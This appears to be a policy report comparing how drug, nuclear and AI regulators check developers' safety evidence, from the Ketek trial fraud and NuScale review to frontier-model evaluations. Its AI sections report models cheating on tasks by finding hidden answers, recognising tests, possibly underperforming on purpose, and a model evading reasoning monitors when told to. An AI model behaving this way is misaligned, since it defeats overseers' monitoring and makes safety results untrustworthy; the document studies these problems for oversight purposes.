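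Anne Kirkman-Campbell, a doctor in Alabama, enrolled 407 patients, more than any other investigator, and Aventis paid her $400 for each. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Sanofi slammed by FDA over failure to act on Ketek fraud* (2007) reports that a nearby site had enrolled 12 patients, and that none of hers withdrew or lost touch with the study. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's hearing record, *Ketek Clinical Study Fraud* (2008), lists more warning signs: her first 300 patients reported no side effects, consent forms carried forged signatures, and many patients had joined within minutes of one another while the office was closed for lunch.

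Aventis had hired a contract research organisation, PPD, to monitor the study. A PPD employee, Ann Marie Cisneros, visited the clinic in February 2002 and after two days was so worried about the patients' safety that she called the ethics board overseeing the trial. Bart Stupak, who chaired the hearing, said that the board did nothing, and that Aventis, PPD and the board had known of the misconduct well before the data went to the FDA. Aventis maintained that it learned of the fraud only after the data had been submitted, from an investigation by FDA agents, who it said had tools that sponsors lack.

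During a routine inspection in October 2002, an FDA inspector suspected that Kirkman-Campbell had made up patients and data, and passed the case to the agency's criminal investigators. They gathered evidence that more than 200 of the 407 patients had never taken part and that one did not exist, according to the FDA's *Notice of Initiation of Disqualification Proceedings and Opportunity to Explain* (2006). She pleaded guilty to fraud, and a court sentenced her to 57 months in prison and ordered her to pay Aventis about $926,000 in restitution.

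Re-analysing the data might have raised suspicions, since hundreds of patients without a single dropout would look odd in any trial. But it would not have proved the fraud, because a statistical program processes invented patient records the same way as real ones. Someone had to visit the clinic to check whether the patients existed.

The FDA's advisers met again in January 2003, after the inspection. Officials showed them the results of study 3014, including Kirkman-Campbell's, but did not mention the doubts about the data. A majority voted for approval. Pink Sheet's *Contentious Ketek correspondence* reports that FDA officials later said they had kept quiet to protect the criminal investigation. On 25 March 2004, the agency's inspectors wrote that the study involved "multiple instances of fraud" and that they could not vouch for the data from any of its sites, according to a memo quoted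 in *Grassley slams FDA for citing fraudulent safety study*, from the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley. The FDA approved Ketek the following month.

FDA officials said they had not relied on the study and had looked in it only for evidence against Ketek. The agency relied mainly on reports of side effects from countries where Ketek was already on sale for evidence of safety, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Grassley letter to FDA Commissioner regarding timing of investigation into Ketek sponsor* (2007). Critics doubted that the agency had set the study aside. Stupak pointed out that the FDA's website still listed it among the material behind the approval. The FDA commissioner replied that the website was wrong, according to FDAnews' *Von Eschenbach Defends Agency Decisions Before House Subcommittee*. David Ross, a former FDA reviewer, said that managers had pressed reviewers to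 change their conclusions.

The decision is hard to defend even on the FDA's account. The advisers had made a large safety trial a condition of approval, and once the FDA discounted study 3014, Aventis had not met it. Reports from doctors abroad were a poor substitute because doctors do not report every case of harm, and without a comparison group it is hard to tell how many patients would have fallen ill anyway. Under approval regulation, a gap in the evidence is supposed to count against the applicant, but here the FDA found other evidence to fill it.

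In January 2006, reports emerged that patients had suffered liver damage and liver failure after taking Ketek, and that some had died. A year later the FDA withdrew its approval for sinusitis and bronchitis, leaving pneumonia as the drug's only approved use. Study 3014 might not have revealed the danger even if it had been conducted honestly. If half the patients had taken Ketek and none had suffered liver failure, the study would have ruled out, with 95% confidence, only liver failure rates above about 1 in 4,000.

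By discounting the bad evidence and approving the drug anyway, the FDA also made it harder to punish Aventis for submitting that evidence. In 2007 an FDA agent recommended prosecuting the company, but the US attorney declined. He reasoned that a conviction was unlikely because the FDA had not relied on the study and had approved the drug while the investigation of Kirkman-Campbell was under way.

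### Which checks would work for AI models

Fixing the protocol in advance would carry over to AI most easily. Before testing a frontier model, a developer could file a plan with the regulator that named the exact model version, the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools the model could use and the score that would count as dangerous. The developer could not then replace a bad result with a better one, as happened in 11 of the antidepressant articles. Testers who found a better method halfway through could still use it if they reported the results from both the old and new methods.

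A protocol can cover only the dangers that someone has thought of. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) considers FDA-style review best suited to specific uses of AI, because the possible harms of a general-purpose model may be impossible to list in advance. A drug regulator has a similar problem with unexpected side effects, but it knows what the drug is for and roughly who will take it. For a frontier model, a protocol would be most useful for harms that are already well defined, such as helping a novice make a pathogen. Some tests for this compare novices with and without the model's help, so clinical trial methods apply almost directly.

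Raw data could be even more useful to AI regulators than to drug regulators. A test log can record every prompt, answer and action, whereas a case report form contains only what a doctor wrote down. The regulator's staff could regrade the answers and check how the developer treated failed runs. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a dangerous task, succeeds in 16 and breaks off in 20 because the test software crashed. If the developer counts the crashes as failures, the success rate is 16%. If it leaves them out, the rate is 20%. Including the incomplete runs therefore makes the model look safer, whereas the usual temptation in drug trials is to leave incomplete cases out, so medicine's rules on missing data would need rewriting.

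Drug companies need permission to begin trials, which makes it hard to rehearse one in secret. AI testing has no ready counterpart to this requirement. An AI developer can run a test privately, see that the model passes, and then file a protocol for the same test. The official result would be accurate and the paperwork complete, but the regulator would not know about the rehearsal or about other tests the developer tried and decided not to register. For a protocol to constrain an AI developer as much as it does a drug company, the regulator would need to know what testing had already taken place or use questions the developer had not seen.

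Site inspection is even harder to copy for AI. In the Ketek case, investigators could compare the submitted forms with a clinic's charts and look for the people named on the forms. An inspector checking a test of an AI model could compare the log with other company records, but the developer controls both. If the test ran on rented computers, the cloud provider's usage records could show when it ran and how much computing power it used. That would be some outside evidence that a test took place, but not that the log contained the model's real answers.

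## How nuclear regulators check the licensee's safety analysis

A company that wants to build a new kind of reactor cannot demonstrate to a regulator what happens when the cooling fails, because the reactor does not exist yet and nobody would deliberately damage one as a test. Most of its safety evidence consists of calculations, supported by experiments on smaller rigs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can therefore use the design to calculate for itself how an accident would unfold. The FDA cannot do this for a drug, because the company's evidence is a record of what happened to patients who took it.

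### From the safety analysis report to the regulator's own codes

The main document in a reactor submission is the final safety analysis report. NRC rules require it to analyse the design and performance of the plant's structures, systems and components. Chapter 15 covers the accidents that the plant must withstand, from a stopped pump to a broken cooling pipe. The applicant must assume that a safety component fails at the worst moment, that ordinary equipment provides no help, and that the most effective control rod (which absorbs neutrons to slow the chain reaction) sticks outside the core.

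For a broken pipe, the rules also require the metal tubes around the fuel to stay below 2,200°F. An applicant that follows the traditional method must assume that the core gives off 20% more heat after shutdown than a standard estimate. NuScale Power, an American company that applied for approval of a small reactor at the end of 2016, added its own pessimistic assumptions, according to the NRC staff's evaluation of its method. Chapter 19 covers rarer chains of failures, including operators' mistakes, with an estimate of how likely each one is.

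NRC staff review the report chapter by chapter. They can also audit the calculations behind it. In one audit of NuScale, they worked mainly from an electronic reading room that gave them access to the company's documents. They did the audit partly to draft requests for additional information, the formal written questions that an applicant must answer. When staff asked NuScale about its fuel, for example, the company replied with new text for the application. Staff accepted the text but kept the item on a tracking list until NuScale had added it to the application. NuScale revised its application five times, and the staff based their final findings in the NRC's *Transient and Accident Analyses* on the fifth revision, from July 2020.

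For some questions, the staff also run their own confirmatory analysis. Their computer code TRACE divides a reactor's pipes and vessels into small volumes and calculates how water, steam and heat move between them over time. MELCOR, which Sandia National Laboratories developed for the NRC, models accidents in which the fuel melts, including how radioactive material spreads. Applicants generally use other codes, but these are not wholly independent of the regulator's. For example, NuScale's main accident code descends from an older government code that also contributed to TRACE. If both codes contain the same mistake, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Running several AI tests has the same weakness if they all miss the same dangers.

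The staff's calculation also depends on an accurate description of the plant. The owners of two plants, North Anna and Davis-Besse, gave the NRC false information, and better software would not have helped.

### How NuScale's calculation differed from the staff's

NuScale's reactor has no main cooling pumps. Hot water rises from the core through a central pipe, called the riser, and sinks back through the space around it, called the downcomer. The water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons and helps keep the reactor shut down.

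After a leak, the emergency cooling system lets the core boil and returns the condensed steam as water. Most of the boron stays behind when water boils, so the downcomer gradually fills with water containing very little boron. If enough of this diluted water surged into the core, the chain reaction could restart. Holes in the riser wall let the boron-rich water mix with the water in the downcomer, but only while the water level is above the holes.

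NuScale recorded errors in its handling of dilution only in February 2020, after the NRC's outside reactor safety committee had discussed the problem and almost three years after the NRC had accepted the application for review. The fullest account of the argument that followed is an NRC supervisor's written reply to Dr. Lu, a reviewer who had refused to endorse the staff's findings.

NuScale wanted an exemption from a rule that requires a system for replacing water lost through small leaks. At an audit in May 2020, it said operators would manage such leaks and proposed to analyse them under normal conditions. The staff disagreed and asked for an analysis that allowed for uncertainties and did not rely on the operators or the ordinary water supply. NuScale did this and concluded that in every scenario the emergency cooling would start before the water fell below the holes.

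The staff disagreed with parts of that analysis, ran their own and found a scenario in which the holes could end up above the water. This scenario required a very small break in one pipe, emergency valves at the unfavourable end of their tolerance, and the pool around the reactor to be at 65°F instead of the usual 100°F.

The staff accepted the design anyway. For this scenario they dropped the usual assumption that one control rod was stuck, and with all the rods in place the reactor would stay shut down. Their supervisor agreed because the combination of events was so unlikely and the staff were judging a request for an exemption. The decision seems reasonable, though it relaxed a standard assumption that the design could not meet. The staff knew about the problem only because they had done their own calculation.

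Lu thought the danger was greater. NuScale had made a favourable assumption about how boron mixed in the core. Lu calculated that if only 95% of the boron-rich water returned to the core, the reactor would restart after 9 hours with one control rod stuck and after 20 hours with every rod inserted. His supervisor replied that experiments had shown boron mixing thoroughly in boiling water, and that the reactor stayed shut down when NuScale repeated its calculation with a more cautious assumption. Lu also cited measurements of boron escaping with the steam that were twice as high as NuScale's formula predicted, but his supervisor considered them irrelevant to conditions inside this reactor.

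In Lu's most serious scenario, operators pumped water into the reactor after dilution had begun. He put the chance of core damage between 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 3 million. The supervisor answered that operators would have to make several deliberate errors, so the scenario belonged with the rare chains of failures in Chapter 19. The NRC's research office had examined it there. Its hand calculations indicated that one kind of injection might cause a sudden surge of power, but only in circumstances the office judged highly unlikely.

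In August 2020, after the safety committee's review, the staff agreed to issue their final evaluation with no open items, as World Nuclear News' *NRC nears completion of NuScale SMR design review* (2020) reported. The NRC certified the design in January 2023. Nobody has operated a reactor of this design, so there is no operating record to check whether Lu was right. But he and his supervisor could at least identify the assumptions they disagreed about and argue about which experiments applied.

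### The British safety case

The NRC prescribes many of the accidents an applicant must analyze and the assumptions it must use. British law instead gives the licensee a general duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and lets the licensee decide how. The licensee must then justify its choices in a safety case.

A safety case typically starts with a broad claim, such as that the fuel will not overheat if the plant loses power, and divides it into narrower ones. One might be that the backup generators will start. The licensee supports each narrower claim with evidence, such as test records for the generators, and explains why these claims are enough to establish the broad one.

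The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) compares the licensee's safety case with its published assessment principles. Rather than check every page, inspectors choose the claims that matter most for safety or involve something new, and trace them to the evidence. Suppose a safety case makes 1,000 claims and an inspector checks 50 at random. If 5% of the claims are flawed, the inspector has a 92% chance of finding at least one bad claim. If there is a single fatal flaw, the chance of finding it is only 5%. Random sampling is a good test of whether the licensee was careless, but an inspector needs expertise to guess where an isolated error might be.

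In 2009 the inspectorate that later became ONR challenged the design of the EPR, a large French reactor. It objected that the computerised systems for running the reactor and for shutting it down in an emergency were too closely connected, so that a single fault might disable both. The designers added a backup that did not use computers. The inspectors only had to establish that the designers could not show that the two systems were independent. They did not have to prove that the original system would fail or design the remedy.

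The British method suits new technology because the regulator does not need a detailed rule for every design. It also relies heavily on the licensee's willingness to look for faults in its own work.

### A paper exercise and a regulator without expertise

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The design allowed fuel to reach a hot pipe in one compartment, and this probably caused the fire. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ, a defence company, had reviewed it as independent adviser.

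Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger. The people who produced the actual safety case assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and they treated the work as paperwork. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and the ministry's project team still accepted the result. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter safety cases, written with help from the people who operate the equipment.

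The Nimrod safety case followed the right format and had an outside reviewer. Neither helped much, because nobody seriously tried to show that the aircraft was unsafe. Developers of AI models could easily make the same mistake, since a new model usually resembles an earlier one that has been in use for months without a catastrophe.

Japan's regulators were too weak to challenge the operator of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, where three reactor cores melted after the tsunami of 11 March 2011 cut off power. The Japanese parliament's investigation commission reported in 2012 that the regulators' lack of expertise had led to "regulatory capture". When Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission considered in 1993 whether plants should prepare for a long loss of all power, it asked the power companies to draft the explanation of why this was unnecessary.

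The regulators also depended on the operator, TEPCO, for data. TEPCO calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi, where the main reactor buildings stood on ground about 10 metres above the sea. It did not give the regulator that figure until four days before the disaster. Earlier disclosure might not have been enough, because the parliamentary commission found that the regulator and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the site's ground level could cut off all power, and that the regulator had not made the company act. The NRC staff who reviewed NuScale had the expertise to reject the company's first proposal and specify the analysis they wanted.

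### Less time for US reviews

The NRC now has less time for such work. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), which accuses the agency of guarding against remote risks without proper regard for the cost. The NRC's shorter target times for safety reviews apply from the day he signed it. The older figures below come from an NRC schedule of April 2024 and the newer ones from the schedule in force in December 2026.

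| Type of review | Target in April 2024 | Target since May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying a light-water reactor design | 42 months | 18 months |
| Permit to construct a reactor | 36 months | 18 months |
| Combined licence to build and operate | 30 to 42 months | 18 months |
| Renewing the licence of an operating light-water reactor | 18 months | 12 months |

These targets cover the period from the NRC's acceptance of an application to the staff's final safety evaluation. The order goes further by requiring the NRC to set a binding 18-month limit for the final decision on a new reactor. The limit must run from the first required step and pause only when the applicant is at fault. The NRC (2026) has said it will comply, but it has left the binding deadlines to a future rule. For now, it has capped the fees it can charge for each review.

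Under one of the first schedules, NRC staff planned to complete a draft evaluation of X-Energy's Texas project by February 2026 and the final one by November 2026, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NRC to review X-Energy’s construction application within 18 months* (2025). The agency has also shortened other parts of the process. In November 2026 it set strict completion dates for contested hearings, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*, and issued a rule on the role of its reactor safety committee, according to Nuclear News' *NRC to make sweeping changes to fuel cycle regs* (2026).

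Other changes affect what the staff will check. Under the order, when the Energy or Defense Department has already tested a design, the NRC should look only at risks from the design's new use. A rule the NRC completed in October 2026 lets applicants reuse the departments' data. The agency says it will still review each application independently and that safety requirements are unchanged, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. In July the NRC (2026) proposed a broad revision of its licensing rules. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the proposal would remove "unnecessary conservatism", according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

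The NuScale case suggests that a shorter review could miss errors. The NRC accepted that application in March 2017, so an 18-month review would have ended in September 2018, well before NuScale recorded its errors on dilution. A tighter schedule might have made everyone look at the main hazards sooner, and the NRC can still refuse an application when it has a deadline. But independent calculations take time and skilled people. In May 2026 Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that the NRC was losing its "very senior, most experienced folks", and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs. With less time and fewer experts, the agency will probably have to accept more of the applicant's analysis without independent checks.

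### Safety cases for frontier AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) proposes that developers write safety cases for their models before major decisions such as release. Each case would state its safety objectives, argue that the model meets them, supply the evidence and define the conditions under which the argument holds. The developer would bear the burden of proof. In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases at an earlier stage, before frontier training runs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about the method as nascent.

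Buhl and colleagues sketch an example in which the objective is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below 1 in 10 million. The developer argues that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, citing tests that show it lacks certain dangerous capabilities. The argument includes a margin for a year of expected progress in prompting and in the software around the model, and for additional training that uses over 10% of the original training's computing power. Once improvements exceed this margin, the developer has to write a new safety case.

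Setting out the argument this way would help an authority find gaps. It could ask why a particular score counts as safe, or what happens when someone gives the model better tools. Showing that the risk is below 1 in 10 million a year would be harder. A developer relying only on experience would need about 30 million years of use without such an event to be 95% confident.

Reactor engineers cannot wait that long either, so they calculate the risk by combining the probabilities of individual failures. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 100 years, and each of its two backup generators fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the generators fail independently, the plant will lose all power once in a million years. If 5% of each generator's failures come from a shared cause that also disables the other, such as a flood, the plant will lose all power about six times in a million years.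 Engineers can estimate these numbers from the records of many similar generators, and they can inspect a plant for shared causes.

An AI developer might try the same calculation for two safeguards, refusal training and a classifier, that each stop 99% of attacks. If they failed independently, one attack in 10,000 would succeed. But attackers look for methods that defeat both, and switch to new methods when old ones stop working, so past failures are a poor guide to future ones. Nobody has a reliable way to calculate how often both safeguards will fail together.

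The regulator's own calculation is even harder to copy. TRACE works because the same physical laws govern water and heat in every reactor, and because researchers have compared its predictions with experiments. Even so, in 2009 the NRC warned the industry that some reactor codes did not properly account for fuel conducting heat less well as it ages. Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer, later found that the effect could raise the peak temperature in one plant's worst-case accident by more than 100°F, according to an NRC press release. The agency then demanded information from 11 plants, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC requests fuel performance info from 11 nuclear plants*. Once engineers understood the error, they could calculate its size and compare the corrected temperature with the 2,200°F limit.

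No comparable theory predicts what a frontier model will do. Developers can forecast fairly well how a model's average error in predicting text will fall as they add computing power and data, but they cannot tell from this whether the model will be able to design a pathogen or will deceive its operators. The NRC could check NuScale's reactor before anyone had built one, but an AI authority that doubted a developer's claim would have to wait until the model existed and then test it.

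That limits what a safety case written before training could establish. The developer could describe how it would secure the model's weights and confine the model during tests, and inspectors could check those arrangements in advance. But its claims about the finished model would be forecasts based on earlier and smaller models.

Regulators have dealt with poor theory before by requiring pessimistic assumptions. The NRC did this in its 1974 rules on broken cooling pipes, written when scientists understood such accidents much less well. In 1988, after years of experiments, the agency began allowing applicants to use realistic calculations with a stated uncertainty instead. An AI authority could similarly tell developers to assume that thieves will steal the model and remove its safeguards. A model too weak to cause serious harm could still pass. For a more capable model, the developer would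 have to show that the safeguards and security will hold or that the model will not misuse its abilities. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

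## Why test results for AI models are harder to rely on

A regulator judging a frontier model from the developer's tests will find the results hard to interpret even when they are accurate. Changing only the software around a model can turn a middling score into a nearly perfect one.

### The software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the foundation that runs the games gave the model two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%.

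ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores from two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model each position, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long.

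| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A tester who had only the Standard harness would conclude that Astra's performance depends heavily on how much it reasons, but with the other harness, the amount of reasoning hardly affects its performance.

ARC Prize publishes both scores because the Standard harness compares all developers' models on the same terms, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with its developer's own features. Readers easily confuse the two. OpenAI featured the 99.9% Provider Adapter score in its launch announcement, and news reports compared it with the previous model GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which was a Standard score. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out this mistake and admits that TNW's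 own coverage had made it.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says its staff were puzzled when the model Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did badly at puzzle games. They turned on two settings that OpenAI already used in its products, and Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. A regulator worried about misuse should care more about the higher score, since a criminal would use whatever software worked best. But a developer has little reason to look for a higher score on a test of dangerous capabilities. A low score would be good news, and even honest staff might not investigate it as carefully.

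Besides the harness, elicitation includes the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety claims, gives examples in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). Meta reported weak results on some tests of hacking ability, but other researchers raised the score on one set of tasks from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. Stein-Perlman says he cherry-picked his examples, so they show that the error can be large but not how common the problem is. In the earlier invented example, weak elicitation misled the regulator slightly more than hiding four failed tests out of five.

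### How to score a model that cheats

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol sometimes cheated, for example by finding hidden answers instead of solving the problem. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same test harness, and the estimate depended on how METR counted those attempts.

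| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success assumes that it could have. Excluding those attempts is not neutral either, because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

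METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, partly because of the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly because of other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Because its own test was inconclusive, the outside tester had to rely partly on the developer's evidence.

A protocol would stop a developer from choosing among these figures after seeing the results. It would not have fixed METR's measurement, though, because METR already had a standard rule and the model's behaviour still made the result unreliable.

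### Tests that mark correct answers wrong

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, and a model solves one if its code passes automatic checks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Most often, the checks required details that were missing from the problem description. In one case they required a function with a particular name, so an otherwise correct solution that used another name would fail.

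OpenAI also found that every frontier model it examined had been trained on at least some of the problems and solutions. Memorized answers raise a model's score and faulty checks lower it, so an outsider who sees only the final score cannot tell which error is larger.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another test, SWE-Bench Pro. It then audited that test and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Engineers judged 249 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, which left 482 sound ones. The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587, so at least 105 of its passes came on broken tasks. Some of the checks accepted incomplete work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, a company that ranks AI models had already dropped the test because some models were copying solutions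 from the projects' records.

Researchers across the industry used these two tests, and the flaws still took a long time to become known. Developers often keep their tests on biological weapons private, for good reasons, which means that far fewer people can look for mistakes in them.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, whereas a drug acts the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined models that act covertly against their instructions. One measure of evaluation awareness, how often a model's written reasoning mentioned that it was being tested, rose from 2% to 20.6% during training. The model may have recognised other tests without mentioning them.

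Later measurements show that counting how often a model mentions being tested can be misleading. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AISI's comparison of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6. The share of cases in which the model mentioned a test without prompting fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, but the share in which it identified the test when asked afterwards rose from 12.5% to 45.5%. If a developer published only the first pair of figures, it would seem to have almost solved the problem of models recognising tests.

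*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use, using 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. Given one of each, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. The weakest models would do so about 76% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

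Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit, because a model that can tell the difference when asked may not think about it otherwise. They also have to assume that the models answer honestly. Their real transcripts came from public collections, which may not resemble any one developer's traffic.

Researchers could avoid having to ask a model whether it recognises a test by reading its internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found signs of test awareness inside all six open models it examined, but these only partly matched what the models wrote. To check such methods, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. The symbol let them know when recognition had occurred. Three kinds of detection method, none of which used the symbol, could not consistently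 predict it better than chance, although the researchers considered this an easy case.

Whether a model recognises a test matters to a regulator only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing remarks about being tested changed how often a model acted covertly, but Donnelly and colleagues cite work on open models in which similar edits had little effect on the answers. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, behave worse because nothing real is at stake, or deliberately underperform. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify the kind of awareness measured.

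### Written reasoning as evidence

Many frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use other AI systems to scan it for signs of deception. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra, states that this has become harder. Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, it succeeded in some tests. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, Astra's system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, called the change a "substantial decrease".

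OpenAI added that the findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that it had seen no evidence of reasoning hidden in coded text. It also considers Astra better behaved overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

METR had explained a few months earlier why such a drop can be hard to interpret. Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious, which gave METR some comfort because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. Astra may well be the better-behaved model. OpenAI's monitors examine its actions as well as its reasoning, so less revealing reasoning need not explain the drop. But an outsider who saw only the number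 of flags could not rule out that explanation.

### Which model the developer tested and who graded it

During training, a developer saves many versions of a model, called checkpoints. It may test one checkpoint, continue training and release a later one. The product that customers use also has safeguards, standing instructions and tools, and these can change after release.

For Sol, METR received both the final checkpoint and a version that OpenAI called "railfree". Having both is useful because safeguards can hide what a model is able to do. Suppose a model refuses 60 out of 100 questions about making a pathogen and answers 30 of the other 40 correctly. If the developer counts refusals as wrong answers, the model scores 30%. But it was right on 75% of the questions it attempted, which may be a better guide to what someone could do with the model after stealing it and removing the safeguards.

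Outsiders sometimes cannot repeat a test. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that some of Anthropic's headline results for these two 2026 models rely on private test software or on configurations that the public cannot use. It adds that this is common in the industry.

Developers also use their own models to grade answers or review tests, because people would take far longer. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, identified 27.4% of the tasks as broken, while human engineers identified 34.1%. The two reviews differed most on checks that let incomplete work pass, which the engineers chose as the most common issue for 9.4% of the tasks and the agents for 4.1%. OpenAI had no obvious reason to want the lower figure, but in a safety test, a grader with the same blind spots as the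 model being tested could make the developer's product look better without anyone noticing. Human experts could regrade a random sample of the answers to estimate the grader's error.

### Whether safety reports support their claims

Most developers describe their tests in a report when they release a model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) graded three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025 against a checklist for chemical and biological tests. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even for its best-documented test, each report left many of the applicable criteria entirely unmet. The numbers at least partly met were 11 of 20 for o3, 11 of 23 for Claude and 5 of 19 for Gemini. None of the reports fully described how the developer elicited the model's capabilities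 or specified what results would have changed its conclusion.

Some of the missing details affected how the models compared. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 had both scored 59% on a virology test in which each question had one correct choice. The test's makers later used a harder format that required every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%, an improvement the easier format had hidden. OpenAI appears to have chosen the easier format in good faith, since it published its report before the makers published their recommended format.

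Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini outscored the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three. The comparison is rough because the experts had taken a harder version of one test, but it makes the results look much less reassuring.

Reed and colleagues graded what the reports disclosed, whereas Stein-Perlman asked whether the results supported the companies' conclusions and judged that they mostly did not. For example, o3 matched or clearly outperformed experts on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI did not explain why it still considered the model below its high-risk threshold. This is one critic's reading, and a company may have had good reasons that it left out. An authority would need to see those reasons before accepting the conclusion.

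Information about outside testers is often missing too. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omitted the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that five leading companies had fuller safety frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and independent audits. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that tests of models' intentions are less reliable than developers' reports suggest, partly because the models probably recognise the tests.

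### Volkswagen and the limits of good faith

An honest developer can run into every problem described so far. OpenAI published the audits that discredited two coding tests it had recommended, and it disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor. A developer acts in bad faith when it knowingly misleads the regulator, for example by reporting only the weaker result when it knows that a better harness revealed a dangerous capability, or by deliberately training a model to behave well on the regulator's tests. The regulator might not be able to tell honest problems from bad faith by looking at the published score.

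Volkswagen deliberately built diesel cars that behaved differently under test. Carmakers run most US emissions tests themselves, in laboratories where the car's wheels turn on rollers. Software in Volkswagen's cars recognised the test from signals such as speed and the position of the steering wheel. It ran the emissions controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road. In its September 2015 notice of violation, the US Environmental Protection Agency reported that this raised nitrogen oxide emissions to as much as 40 times the legal limit.

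The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted in ordinary driving. The engineers put portable instruments in three cars and drove them around California. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly complied, which made faulty instruments an unlikely explanation. Both Volkswagens passed when tested in the California regulator's laboratory.

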